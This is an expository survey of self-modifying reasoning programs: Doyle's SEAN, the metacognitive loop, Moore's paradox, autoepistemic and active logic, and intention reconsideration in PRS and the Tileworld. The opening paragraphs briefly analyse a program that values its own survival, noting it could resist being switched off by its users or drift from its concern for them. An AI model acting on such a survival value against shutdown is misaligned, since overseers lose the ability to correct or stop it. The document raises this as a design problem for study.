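This value could stop the program from making a fatal change if the program foresees the danger and considers the value in time. It offers no protection when the program fails to foresee the danger, for example if it deletes a backup procedure that it has not used for a year and then needs it. The value would also have no effect on changes that a primitive makes without deliberation.

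Survival also does not guarantee that the program keeps its other values. A program that gradually lost all concern for its users but kept running would have survived. Doyle says that a machine should also take responsibility for any other conditions it is charged with maintaining, but the designer would need to supply policies for these. A program that values survival could even act against its users, since it has a reason not to let them switch it off, and the designer would need a further policy to override that reason.

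It is also unclear what a program must keep through its changes to remain the same program. If it may change any part of itself, it could end up with nothing in common with the original. Doyle raises this question in a footnote and leaves it for a later paper. The question becomes practical when he elsewhere imagines the program moving to a new computer, with or without ending its previous "self".

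The program could even reason itself out of valuing survival. Doyle argues that it cannot justify this value by appealing to its other attitudes, because they need justification too. It can only answer that its present ways have kept it running and others might not, which will persuade it only if it already wants to survive. Doyle adds that the program could see that its survival has no importance apart from its own values, and he calls this the program's absurdity. He does not propose to prevent such thoughts, because they come with the ability to reflect.

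### A tested successor: the metacognitive loop

Researchers at the University of Maryland later built systems that repair themselves when a prediction fails. Anderson and Perlis call their method the metacognitive loop in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005). The system notes that something is wrong, assesses the problem, and guides a response into place.

The system notices problems by forming expectations and treating a violated expectation as a contradiction. Suppose it expects to see someone at a restaurant at noon, but the person doesn't come. At noon it asserts that it sees the person, which contradicts what its sensors report. It looks up the contradiction in a list of problem types, finds "missed appointment", and tries the first response listed, which is to telephone. If nothing on the list fits, it can ask for help, proceed by trial and error, postpone the task or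 give up.

Anderson and Perlis deliberately kept their loop simpler than SEAN's deliberation, so that the system would not get bogged down in its own repairs.

Their main test used a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, describe the design. The learner moved around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. For each action *a* in each square *s*, it kept an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward the action would lead to. After each move, it updated the estimate:

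*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 0.5 × (*r* + 0.9 × max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here *r* is the reward it just received, and max *Q*(*s*′, *b*) is its highest estimate for any action *b* in the new square *s*′. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it moved at random.

The learner had 10,000 turns to learn the rewards before they changed abruptly. In the most extreme cases, one corner's reward went from +10 to −10 and the other's from −10 to +10. The researchers tested 22 changes, 20 times each. They measured performance as the learner's average reward per turn, divided by the best average possible with those rewards.

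When the rewards switch in this way, the learner has trouble finding the good corner because it has learned to avoid it. Even from a neighboring square, it enters the corner only if it moves at random (probability 0.05) and in the right one of four directions (probability ¼), which is a 1 in 80 chance per turn.

Anderson and Perlis compared the ordinary learner with two versions that monitored their own average reward, the time between rewards, and the reward in each square. They report that the ordinary learner did worse the larger the change was. The simpler monitoring version discarded everything it had learned and started again after three violations of its expectations, and it did better than the ordinary learner after large changes.

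The more sophisticated version could also do nothing or make a small adjustment. If rewards took longer to arrive than expected, it first assumed it was going around in circles, so it made more random moves. It relearned everything only if this didn't help, or if the rewards were very different from what it expected. This version did best overall, but it did less well after medium-sized changes. The time between rewards was a very useful warning sign, but the average reward per turn was not.

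Anderson and colleagues defend the simple grid by arguing that recovery should be even harder in a complex world. This is a good reason to expect the problem to be common, but it doesn't show that the same remedy would work there. Starting again takes little time in a grid of 64 squares, but a program that has spent years learning could lose a great deal by it.

Needless repairs also harm performance. Anderson and colleagues calculate that, leaving aside the resources used for monitoring, the loop improves performance if *D* × *V* > *F* × *I*, where *D* is the number of real problems it detects, *V* the average gain from responding to one, *F* the number of false alarms, and *I* the average loss from each. If a useful repair gains four times as much as a needless one loses, the loop helps as long as more than one alarm in five is real. It can't help with a change it doesn't detect, such as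 a new reward in a place the learner avoids.

A dialogue system with the same kind of loop came closer to revising a particular belief, as SEAN would. In one test, a user asked it to send "the Boston train" to New York. It sent a train, and the user replied, "No, send the Boston train to New York." An earlier system would have sent the same train again. The new system recognized the contradiction, concluded that it might have misunderstood which train the user meant, and chose another train in Boston. If there wasn't another, it asked for the train's name.

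Anderson and Perlis propose a design in which almost every part of the system can change, but the module that runs the loop stays fixed. They mention that this module could be trained too, but don't pursue the idea. *Reflective Reasoning*, a Maryland dissertation that Perlis supervised, comes closer to SEAN. It outlines an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions whose beliefs include parts of its own formal description, so it can reason about and change those parts. The dissertation includes a preliminary version of a conversational agent built on this model.

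*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) considers a different problem, that the learning process itself may have become unreliable. Its learner monitors its own stability, restricts learning when the process seems unreliable, and gradually lifts the restrictions as stability improves. The Maryland learner responds to serious trouble by relearning everything, which would be the wrong response if the learning process were causing the trouble.

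## Can a reasoner hold true beliefs about beliefs that are changing?

A program that revises its own attitudes needs correct beliefs about them, but some of these beliefs become false as soon as the program forms them. The classic example is the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation in the 1940s that it would be absurd for him to say that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but doesn't believe that he did. The statement could still be true, since he might have forgotten going, and someone else could say it about him without absurdity.

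If B*p* means "I believe *p*", Moore's sentence has the form *p* ∧ ¬B*p*. Jaakko Hintikka's explanation of 1962, which *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020) defends in a weaker system, is that the sentence is consistent but nobody can consistently believe it:

1. Someone who believes the whole sentence believes both parts, so B*p* and B¬B*p* hold.
2. If they are aware of what they believe, B*p* leads to BB*p*.
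3. They now believe both B*p* and ¬B*p*, which contradict each other.

Step 2 uses *positive introspection*, the assumption that a reasoner who believes something also believes that they believe it. Without this assumption, the reasoner avoids the contradiction but still falsely believes ¬B*p*.

Suppose a user tells SEAN, "It's raining, and you don't believe it", and SEAN accepts the report as long as it doesn't believe it is raining. The report supports "it is raining", which supports "I believe it is raining", which defeats the report. Once the report is out, its consequences go out too, and the report comes back in. This loop has no solution, like the node that is in exactly when it is out. SEAN would do better to keep the claim that it is raining and discard the claim that it doesn't believe so.

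### Truths that do not survive being learned

Dynamic epistemic logic studies how learning a sentence affects its truth. It represents what someone knows as the set of situations they consider possible. When they learn a sentence, they discard every situation in which it was false.

Suppose it is raining, but a program can't tell whether it is. The sentence "It is raining and you don't know it" is true if it is raining and false if it isn't, so when the program learns this, it rules out the possibility that it isn't raining. It now knows that it is raining, which makes the sentence false. The program has still learned that the sentence was true before the program learned it.

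In *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (2010), Holliday and Icard call a sentence *successful* if it always remains true when someone learns it, and *self-refuting* if it always becomes false. Hans van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi examined both kinds in a range of scenarios in 2006.

The surprise examination shows how easily people assume that an announcement stays true after it is made. A teacher announces an exam on Wednesday, Thursday or Friday, and adds that the pupils won't know the day beforehand. They reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would know. With Friday excluded, they rule out Thursday in the same way, and then Wednesday. They conclude that there can't be an exam, and are surprised when it takes place on Wednesday. Gerbrandy (2007), in *The surprise examination in dynamic epistemic logic*, argues that the failure of this assumption, known as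 success, is central to the puzzle. On one reading, the announcement excludes only Friday. A Thursday exam would have been a surprise before the announcement, but not once the pupils have excluded Friday. Their mistake is to use the announcement a second time as if it must still be true.

Holliday and Icard prove that for a single reasoner with full introspection, meaning one that knows both what it knows and what it does not know, every unsuccessful sentence is a version of Moore's, though the resemblance is sometimes hard to see. One example is "it is raining, and for all you know the match is on". If the program knows that matches take place only in dry weather, learning that it is raining makes the second half false.

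A program with incomplete introspection can also make a true sentence about its beliefs false by learning it. Suppose a program would get an error message if its printer broke. The printer works, but the program is unsure whether it does and hasn't noticed that it is unsure. Someone tells it, "You don't know whether the printer works." The program reasons that it would have known if the printer were broken, so the printer must work. The sentence was true and is now false, although it was only about what the program knew. SEAN could easily be in this position, because its faster interpreter leaves gaps in its records.

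Holliday and Icard note that a sentence is always "successful", meaning that it stays true after a reasoner learns it, if it contains only plain facts, their negations, "and", "or", and claims that the reasoner knows something. Claims of ignorance can become false when learned. The pattern reverses when a program gives up beliefs. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) considers hedged announcements, which tell a reasoner that something *might* be true. Claims about what the reasoner considers possible stay true after these announcements, but "the cable has snapped, and you believe it hasn't" does not. On hearing that this might be so, the program stops believing that the cable is sound, which makes the second half false. SEAN both learns things and gives them up, so sentences of either class can become false for it.

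A designer also cannot expect a fast general test for unsuccessful sentences. Holliday and Icard include a proof by Johan van Benthem that testing whether a sentence is successful is coNP-complete even for one fully introspective reasoner, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

### Autoepistemic logic

Another Moore, the computer scientist Robert C. Moore of SRI International, started from the same puzzle. In the project report *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, Moore (1983) asked why "P is true, but I don't believe P" is odd when the same statement about someone else is not. He answered with a logic for reasoners who draw conclusions from what they do and don't believe. *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (Moore, 1985) presented this *autoepistemic logic* as a repair of McDermott and Doyle's earlier logic, which had some peculiar consequences.

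In this logic, L*p* means "I believe *p*". Given a set of premises *A*, a *stable expansion* is a set of beliefs *T* such that

*T* = {φ : *A* ∪ {Lψ : ψ ∈ *T*} ∪ {¬Lψ : ψ ∉ *T*} ⊢ φ}

In words, *T* contains exactly what follows from the premises together with a complete and correct list of what is and isn't in *T*. Because *T* appears on both sides, the formula is a test that a set of beliefs can pass or fail, and there may be one set that passes, several, or none. Three theories with a single premise each show this:

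| Premise | Example | If *p* is in *T* | If *p* is not in *T* | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬L*p* → *q* | If I don't believe the meeting has moved, it is in the usual room. | Fails, because nothing supports *p*. | Passes, with *q* in *T*. | One |
| L*p* → *p* | If I believe the printer works, it works. | Passes, because L*p* gives *p*. | Passes, because nothing gives *p*. | Two |
| ¬L*p* → *p* | If I don't believe the alarm is set, it is set. | Fails, because nothing supports *p*. | Fails, because ¬L*p* gives *p*. | None |

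The second theory allows the program to believe that the printer works with no reason except that belief itself. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) notes that such self-supported beliefs motivated most of the later alternatives to Moore's logic. SEAN's reason maintenance system excludes them by requiring well-founded arguments.

The two systems still correspond closely. One can translate a justification into autoepistemic logic by writing each inlist item *a* as *a* and each outlist item *b* as ¬L*b*. A justification of *p* by *p* then becomes *p* → *p*, which gives no support to *p*, rather than L*p* → *p*, which does. *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models* describes the results behind this correspondence. Because of it, an algorithm that finds the states allowed by Doyle's earlier TMS can also find the expansions of theories of this restricted form.

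If the premise is the philosopher's sentence, *p* ∧ ¬L*p*, the only expansion contains every sentence in the language. *T* has to contain *p*, so L*p* is added to the premises and contradicts ¬L*p*, and every sentence follows from a contradiction.

A stable expansion describes a finished state of belief but not how the reasoner reaches it. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (2011) makes this precise by treating an expansion as a one-step derivation, in which the reasoner assumes the whole set of beliefs and then checks that it assumed nothing wrong and left nothing out. Moore's original definition gave no method for constructing a set of beliefs, which made it hard to prove that any existed, so Moore (1984), in *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic*, gave an alternative based on possible situations. A program can find the expansions by guessing, for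 each sentence that appears after an L, whether it believes that sentence, and then checking the guess. With *n* such sentences, there are up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> guesses.

Suppose the program with the first theory learns that the meeting has moved, so that *p* becomes a premise. Its old expansion contained ¬L*p* and *q*. The new one contains *p* and L*p*, but not *q*. Each expansion is correct about what it contains, but the definition doesn't cover the time between the two, when a real program might have learned *p* and still be acting on *q*.

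### Putting a date on each belief about beliefs

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, object that logicians usually study only the "final tray" of conclusions, although an agent in a changing world may never reach a final set. They designed *step-logic*, in which the reasoner draws one round of conclusions at each tick of a clock. Perlis and others later generalized the approach and renamed it *active logic*, according to a grant abstract on Grantome.

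The reasoner can refer to time steps. Now(6) means it is step 6, and K(5, *p*) means the reasoner knew *p* at step 5 (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis don't distinguish knowledge from belief here). If the reasoner learns *p* at step 6, ¬K(5, *p*) remains true because it is about step 5, whereas an undated "I don't know *p*" would become false.

The reasoner's knowledge of its own beliefs always describes the previous step. At step 5 it can't add "I don't know *p* at step 5" to its beliefs for step 5, because the addition would change the set being described. Instead, it records at step 6 what it didn't know at step 5. There are infinitely many sentences it doesn't know, and it can hold only finitely many beliefs, so it does this only for sentences that occur somewhere within its beliefs.

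The full system has seven rules. At each step, the reasoner:

- reads the clock;
- adds new observations;
- applies either of two forms of *modus ponens* (from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", infer *q*);
- records what it did not know one step earlier;
- notes any sentence that it believes together with its negation;
- carries its other beliefs forward, except the old time and any pair it has noted as contradictory.

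Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis test this on a problem from Robert Moore, in which someone reasons that they have no brother because they would know if they had one. Let *b* be "I have a brother". The rule is that if it is now step *x* and the reasoner didn't know *b* at step *x* − 1, then ¬*b*. A reasoner with this rule and no evidence about brothers at step 5 records at step 6 that it didn't know *b* at step 5, written ¬K(5, *b*), and concludes ¬*b* at step 7.

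In a harder case, it also believes at step 5 that its parents have two sons (*s*), and that if so, it has a brother (*s* → *b*):

| Step | New conclusions | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | *b*, ¬K(5, *b*) | It infers *b* from *s*, and records that it didn't know *b* at step 5. |
| 7 | ¬*b* | It applies the rule about brothers to ¬K(5, *b*). |
| 8 | Contradiction at step 7 | It notices that it believed *b* and ¬*b*. |
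| 9 | *b* | It carries neither forward, but infers *b* again from *s*. |

The reasoner doesn't infer the false conclusion ¬*b* again. It could do so only if it had lacked *b* one step earlier, and it has had *b* since step 6. In a traditional logic, it could have inferred any statement from the contradiction.

One drawback of this approach is that, for two steps, the reasoner believes both that it has a brother and that it doesn't, and it could act on either belief. It also doesn't believe many obvious consequences of its beliefs until it has had time to infer them. At every step, it makes a new record for each sentence it is aware of but doesn't believe, so the records pile up. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis planned to keep only the relevant beliefs active, but left the problem of finding them for later papers.

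The form of the rules also affects the results. In ordinary logic, "if it is step *x* and I didn't know *b* at *x* − 1, then ¬*b*" is equivalent to "if it is step *x*, then if I didn't know *b* at *x* − 1, ¬*b*". But from the second version, the reasoner infers at step 7 that if it didn't know *b* at step 5, ¬*b*. It keeps both this conditional and the record that it didn't know *b* at step 5, so it infers ¬*b* again at every later step, whatever it has since learned about its brother. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis called this a dangling time parameter and had no general remedy.

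The logic also doesn't identify the source of a contradiction. If the reasoner had separate evidence for *b* and for ¬*b*, it would keep inferring both. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis hoped to add a way of tracing beliefs back to their origins, as Doyle's and de Kleer's systems do. They prove that their reasoner stays consistent if all its observations are logical truths that don't mention the current time, a condition that excludes nearly every useful observation. They only conjecture that there is a powerful class of such logics in which a reasoner always recovers from a finite number of contradictory observations.

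They also criticize Doyle for stopping the main reasoning while a separate device handles contradictions, even though resolving a conflict can require any of the program's knowledge. This criticism is fair to the TMS of the 1970s but less fair to SEAN, which was supposed to deliberate about conflicts using all of its knowledge.

### Which state does a revised belief describe?

The AGM theory of belief revision was developed for beliefs about the world, and it has trouble with beliefs about beliefs. André Fuhrmann pointed out the problem in 1989, and Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz returned to it in 1999.

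The main trouble comes from *preservation*, the postulate that if new information is consistent with what a reasoner believes, the reasoner keeps all its old beliefs. Suppose a fully introspective program has no opinion about whether it is raining (*p*):

1. It doesn't believe *p*, so it believes ¬B*p*.
2. It learns *p*. This is consistent with its beliefs, because *p* ∧ ¬B*p* is consistent.
3. By preservation, it still believes ¬B*p*.
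4. By introspection, it now believes B*p*, which contradicts ¬B*p*.

A fully introspective reasoner's beliefs must meet Robert Stalnaker's conditions for a *stable set*. *Embedding Non-Ground Logic Programs into Autoepistemic Logic for Knowledge Base Combination* (2008) states that such a set contains everything that follows from it, contains Lφ ("φ is believed") whenever it contains φ, and contains ¬Lφ whenever it doesn't contain φ. One consistent stable set can never be part of a larger one, because the larger set would contain some φ that the smaller one lacks, and so would contain both Lφ and the ¬Lφ from the smaller set. A fully introspective reasoner that learns something new must therefore also give up an old belief.

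Giving up a belief causes the opposite problem. AGM contraction only removes beliefs, but when an introspective program stops believing *p*, it has to start believing ¬B*p*.

The problem has two solutions, depending on whether "I believe *p*" describes the state before or after the revision. If it describes the earlier state, the program can learn *p* and keep ¬B*p*, which now means that it didn't believe *p* before. It can even accept the philosopher's whole sentence. But it then has no beliefs about its present state until it inspects its beliefs again. Active logic works roughly this way, using dates to make clear which state each belief is about.

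If "I believe *p*" describes the new state, the program must drop ¬B*p* when it learns *p*, so preservation can apply only to beliefs about the world. The postulate that a reasoner always comes to believe what it learns also needs an exception for Moore's sentence. SEAN could put B*p* on the outlist of ¬B*p*, so that learning *p* removes ¬B*p* automatically. The program's beliefs about itself would then be up to date, but it would no longer know that it once didn't believe *p* unless it had also stored a dated record.

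### When belief is a predicate of sentences

So far, B has been an *operator*, which attaches to a sentence to make a longer one. A program can instead name its sentences and treat belief as a *predicate* that applies to named things, as "red" might. SEAN takes this second approach, stating its attitudes with names for its concepts, as in BELIEF(R1). This lets it make general statements about its beliefs, such as "some of my beliefs came from an old calendar". But if the language can describe its own sentences in enough detail, it also contains a sentence D equivalent to "I do not know D". An operator can't produce D, because D would have to contain itself.

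Richard Montague proved in 1963 that this makes some natural assumptions about knowledge inconsistent. Suppose that whatever the program knows is true, and that it knows whatever has a proof:

1. If the program knows D, then D is true, so it doesn't know D. Therefore it doesn't know D.
2. D is equivalent to that conclusion, so this proves D.
3. The program knows whatever has a proof, so it knows D, which contradicts step 1.

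Beliefs can be false, so one might hope that belief avoids the problem. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that it doesn't. Suppose that a program believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, including the basic facts about its own sentences, that it believes that it believes whatever it believes, and that it believes that its beliefs are true. Let D now be equivalent to "I do not believe D":

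1. The program believes that if it believes D, D is true. It also believes that if D is true, it doesn't believe D.
2. It infers that it doesn't believe D.
3. This is equivalent to D, so it believes D.
4. By introspection, it believes that it believes D. This contradicts step 2, so it believes every sentence.

The obvious step of dropping the program's immodest assumption that all its beliefs are true is not enough to prevent inconsistency. KD45, a common logic of belief, makes the more modest assumption that the reasoner has full introspection and its beliefs never conflict. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that this logic also becomes inconsistent once the reasoner can form self-referential sentences, because Löb's theorem then applies to its beliefs.

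SEAN doesn't meet Thomason's conditions, because it draws only some of the consequences of its beliefs and doesn't introspect automatically. In SEAN, D would create another loop without a solution, with BELIEF(D) on D's outlist and D on BELIEF(D)'s inlist. The loop would arise even though nothing in the program's environment had gone wrong.

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1986 that a program can keep the predicate and remain consistent if the general assumptions about belief apply only to sentences that one could also write with an operator. D is still a sentence of the language, but the assumptions don't apply to it, so the proofs fail at their first step.

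The restriction also excludes sentences that aren't paradoxical. The usual operator language can't express "some of my beliefs are false" or "I have more than five options", because these sentences generalize over whatever the program believes or is considering. Many of SEAN's policies have conditions like these. The program could still state and use them, but the consistency proof wouldn't cover introspection about them.

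### Acting on a belief about oneself

Suppose SEAN has a policy of calling the organizer if it doesn't know where a meeting is. At step 5 it doesn't know. At step 6, while it is looking up the number, a passer-by mentions the room. At step 7 it is ready to call.

If the program relies on the dated record ¬K(5, *room*), it makes a pointless call even though the record is true. The record is useful for explaining afterwards why the program looked up the number, or for a policy of asking for help after fifty steps without an answer, but it is a poor reason to call now. The intention to call should depend on the undated "I don't know the room", with the room's location on the outlist. The intention then goes out at step 6, as soon as the reason maintenance system has processed the news. A program that acts on its own ignorance therefore needs both dated and undated beliefs.

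Autoepistemic logic is more useful to the designer than to the running program. Before installing a set of policies, the designer can check whether they have exactly one expansion and catch a rule like the one about the alarm. Dynamic epistemic logic helps with messages from other people. If the organizer says, "The room has changed, and you don't know it", the program should store the new fact, but it should store the remark about its ignorance only with a date. The restriction of des Rivières and Levesque matters if the program has general rules for introspection, because it identifies sentences to which the program can apply those rules without risk of paradox.

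Some time still passes between the program's last check of its beliefs and its action. Doyle's assumption that deliberation won't change the property a policy has detected has to hold throughout that interval. If the program checks the condition again just before it dials, the interval shrinks from the whole deliberation to a step or two.

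## How often should an agent reconsider its intentions?

Checking an intention takes time, and the program's surroundings can change during the check. A program that reconsiders everything before every step may never finish a plan, but one that never reconsiders will climb a ladder to change a light bulb that someone else has already changed. SEAN's careful interpreter is close to the first extreme, because in every cycle it decides again which desires to pursue and which intention to work on.

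SEAN's recorded reasons solve part of this problem with little computation, since the program drops an intention as soon as the reason for it no longer holds. They don't help when the original purpose still stands but a better way of achieving it, or something more important, turns up. The program then has to compare the new option with its intention, and there is no way to tell in advance whether the comparison will change anything.

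### Intentions as a filter

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that intentions are useful partly because they limit what an agent has to think about. For example, someone who has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon can concentrate on how to get there, ignore options that would make her miss it, and plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for artificial agents.

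In this design, an agent considers a new option either because it might help to complete an existing plan or because something in the environment has changed. Each option then meets two tests at the same time:

- The *compatibility filter* checks whether the agent could take the option and still carry out its existing plans. If so, the option goes on to deliberation.
- The *filter override* checks whether the option is of a kind that justifies reopening a plan. If so, the agent deliberates about it even if it conflicts with the plan, and may still decide to keep the plan.

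The agent ignores an option that fails both tests. This saves time only if the tests are much faster than deliberation, so Bratman and colleagues suggest simple checks, such as whether two actions overlap in time and place. They accept that a simple filter will sometimes make mistakes.

The filter also excludes more options when the agent's plans are more detailed. If the agent intends to buy a book with cash, the filter excludes spending all its cash on lunch, but if it intends only to buy the book, the filter allows the lunch because the agent can still pay for the book by credit card. Bratman and colleagues therefore want agents to leave details open until they need them.

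Their main example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display and brings a new picture tube, assuming the old one has burned out. On arrival, it discovers an alternative to its plan. The table gives six versions of the story.

| What Rosie discovers | Does it reconsider? | Result | Was this the right policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down. | Yes | It turns the contrast up and saves the cost of a tube. | Yes |
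| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better. | Yes | It repairs the tube, but the decision took more time than it was worth. | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon. | Yes | It replaces the tube, as it would have done anyway. | No |
| There is a spare tube of another kind, which is worse. | No | It uses the tube it brought. | Yes |
| The spare tube is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy. | No | It uses the worse tube. | No |
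| The spare tube is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work. | No | It uses the worse tube. | Yes |

Rosie does the same thing in the last two cases, which differ only in how much effort the comparison would have taken. So an agent that knowingly passes over a better option is not necessarily badly designed.

Bratman and colleagues say that no override can get all such cases right. They add that if an override prompted deliberation exactly when it would lead to a worthwhile change, the deliberation would be unnecessary, since the agent could just take the new option whenever the override responded. The designer can only choose rules that work well for a type of case. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If spare tubes differ very little, Rosie should not reconsider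 which one to use, even though it will sometimes miss a better one.

In a footnote, they suggest that the agent might eventually adjust the override itself, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. This is close to what Doyle wanted from SEAN. But an agent remembers its fruitless deliberations and often never finds out what it missed by ignoring an option, so its experience would tend to make it less and less willing to reconsider, unless it sometimes used spare time to review the options it had ignored.

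### The Procedural Reasoning System

Researchers at SRI International, where Israel and Pollack worked, were building a system with a similar division between quick default choices and slower deliberation. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controls a mobile robot. PRS represents the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so it can reason about and change them.

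Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, explain how PRS works. It has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of plans, and a partly ordered set of intentions, which are the plans it has chosen to carry out. It repeats three steps:

1. Find the plans whose triggering conditions match its new beliefs and goals.
2. Choose one or more of these plans and add them to its intentions.
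3. Choose an intention that doesn't have to wait for another, and take its next step. This means either executing a primitive or adding new subgoals.

Some PRS plans are *meta-level* plans, which act on the system's own beliefs, goals and intentions. They can, for example, choose between several triggered plans, suspend an intention until some condition holds, or put an urgent intention ahead of the others. PRS runs meta-level plans like any other plan and can interrupt them after any primitive step.

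SEAN's TORPID also reasons about its own intentions, but does so by default. PRS has a quick built-in method for every choice, and a meta-level plan replaces that method only when the plan's triggering condition holds. The designer can therefore make PRS more cautious by having meta-level plans respond to more situations, or bolder by having them respond to fewer.

By default, PRS is fairly bold. Once it has chosen a plan for achieving a goal, it keeps to that plan even if a better one becomes available. If the plan fails, PRS tries every other applicable plan once and drops the goal if they all fail. Georgeff and Ingrand considered having PRS drop a goal only after proving it impossible, but a system rarely has enough information about the world to prove this. A system that kept retrying the same plans could go on forever.

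### How quickly PRS notices a change

PRS matches its plans against new events without drawing any further inferences, so there is a limit to how long it can take to notice an event. Let *p* be the longest time that a primitive takes, *n* the largest number of events per second, and *t* the longest time PRS needs to find the plans that an event triggers. During a cycle of *R* seconds, up to *nR* events can occur, and processing them takes up to *nRt* seconds. The longest cycle therefore satisfies *R* = *p* + *nRt*, which gives

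*R* = *p* / (1 − *nt*)

as long as *nt* is less than 1. As an illustration, suppose a primitive takes at most 0.2 seconds and matching an event takes at most 0.01 seconds. With 20 events per second, PRS notices each one within 0.25 seconds. With 80 per second, the limit rises to 1 second, and at 100 per second there is no longer any guarantee.

This limit covers only the time PRS takes to notice an event. PRS may then need a meta-level plan to decide how to respond, which can take much longer. According to Georgeff and Ingrand, suitable meta-level plans can also guarantee a limit on the decision time, but how to construct them was still a research question. SEAN couldn't guarantee even the first limit, because finding its relevant policies could take any number of inferences.

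### Diagnosing faults on the space shuttle

Georgeff and Ingrand applied PRS to the thrusters that control the space shuttle's orientation. The application contained more than 100 plans and 1,000 facts about the thruster system. Two copies of PRS worked together. One handled the sensors and valves, and the other followed the malfunction procedures from the shuttle's manuals. *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes several test cases, which Georgeff and Ingrand ran on a simulator.

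In one case, one of two pressure sensors on a propellant tank sticks at 170 psi (pounds per square inch), while the other correctly reads 245. The low reading sets off an alarm, so the second copy requests the tank's pressure from the first. Meanwhile, the first copy has detected that the sensors disagree. If it answered immediately, it would incorrectly report the average of the two readings, 207 psi.

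A meta-level plan prevents this by putting safety checks ahead of other intentions. The first copy waits a few seconds in case the disagreement is temporary, finds that 170 psi is outside the normal range, and decides to ignore that sensor. It then reports 245 psi, and the second copy concludes that the alarm was false.

PRS also has to avoid reacting too soon. When an astronaut closes a valve, the switch and the position indicator disagree for about two seconds while the valve moves. PRS forms an intention to check this, but suspends it until the two agree or ten seconds have passed. It warns the astronaut only if the indicator still hasn't settled.

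In these tests, PRS could detect and recover from most of the thruster system's possible malfunctions, but Georgeff and Ingrand thought critical research problems had to be solved before it would be reliable enough for use in space. The tests show little about weighing old intentions against new options, because the meta-level plan in the sensor case just follows a fixed priority. Georgeff and Ingrand acknowledge this is quite a weak form of planning and credit much of the system's success to its rich set of ready-made plans.

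### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

To measure how much commitment helps, researchers needed an environment whose rate of change they could control. In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced one called the Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by moving tiles into holes while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment could improve performance.

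Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles, and earned extra points for matching the shapes of tiles to holes. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 time units, where one unit is the time the agent takes to move one square. Pollack measured effectiveness by the agent's score, adjusted to a common scale.

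More committed agents tended to do better, but beyond a certain point more commitment made no difference. The table compares the most and least committed agents. The *t* value is the difference between their average scores relative to the variation between trials, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a real difference.

| Rate of change | *t* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | No |
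| 5 | 3.15 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | No |

The advantage was also largest when the world changed at a moderate rate. Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world the agent has few new options to ignore and plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, ignoring options saves more valuable time. But the agent can then complete only a small share of its tasks, so missing a good one matters more. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly all their tasks.

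### What further thought is worth

These agents had a fixed degree of commitment. A program could instead estimate each time whether further deliberation is worthwhile. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991) proposed treating deliberation as an action with a value of its own. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, applied this idea to agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. In slightly simplified notation, the estimated value of a deliberation *d* is

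*V*(*d*) = E[*U*(*a*<sub>*d*</sub>) − *U*(*a*<sub>0</sub>)] − *C*(*d*)

Here *a*<sub>0</sub> is what the program will do if it stops deliberating now, *a*<sub>*d*</sub> is what it will do after deliberation *d*, *U* is the value of an action ignoring delay, E is the expected (average) value, and *C*(*d*) is the value lost to the time *d* takes. The program carries out the deliberation with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise does *a*<sub>0</sub>.

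Suppose Rosie's plan to replace the tube is worth $50. There is a 30% chance that comparing the alternatives would reveal a repair worth $70, and otherwise Rosie would replace the tube anyway. The expected benefit of deliberating is 0.3 × $20 = $6. If deliberating takes ten minutes and each minute of delay costs 40 cents, the net benefit is $6 − $4 = $2, so Rosie should deliberate. If each minute costs 80 cents, the net benefit is $6 − $8 = −$2, so Rosie should replace the tube without deliberating.

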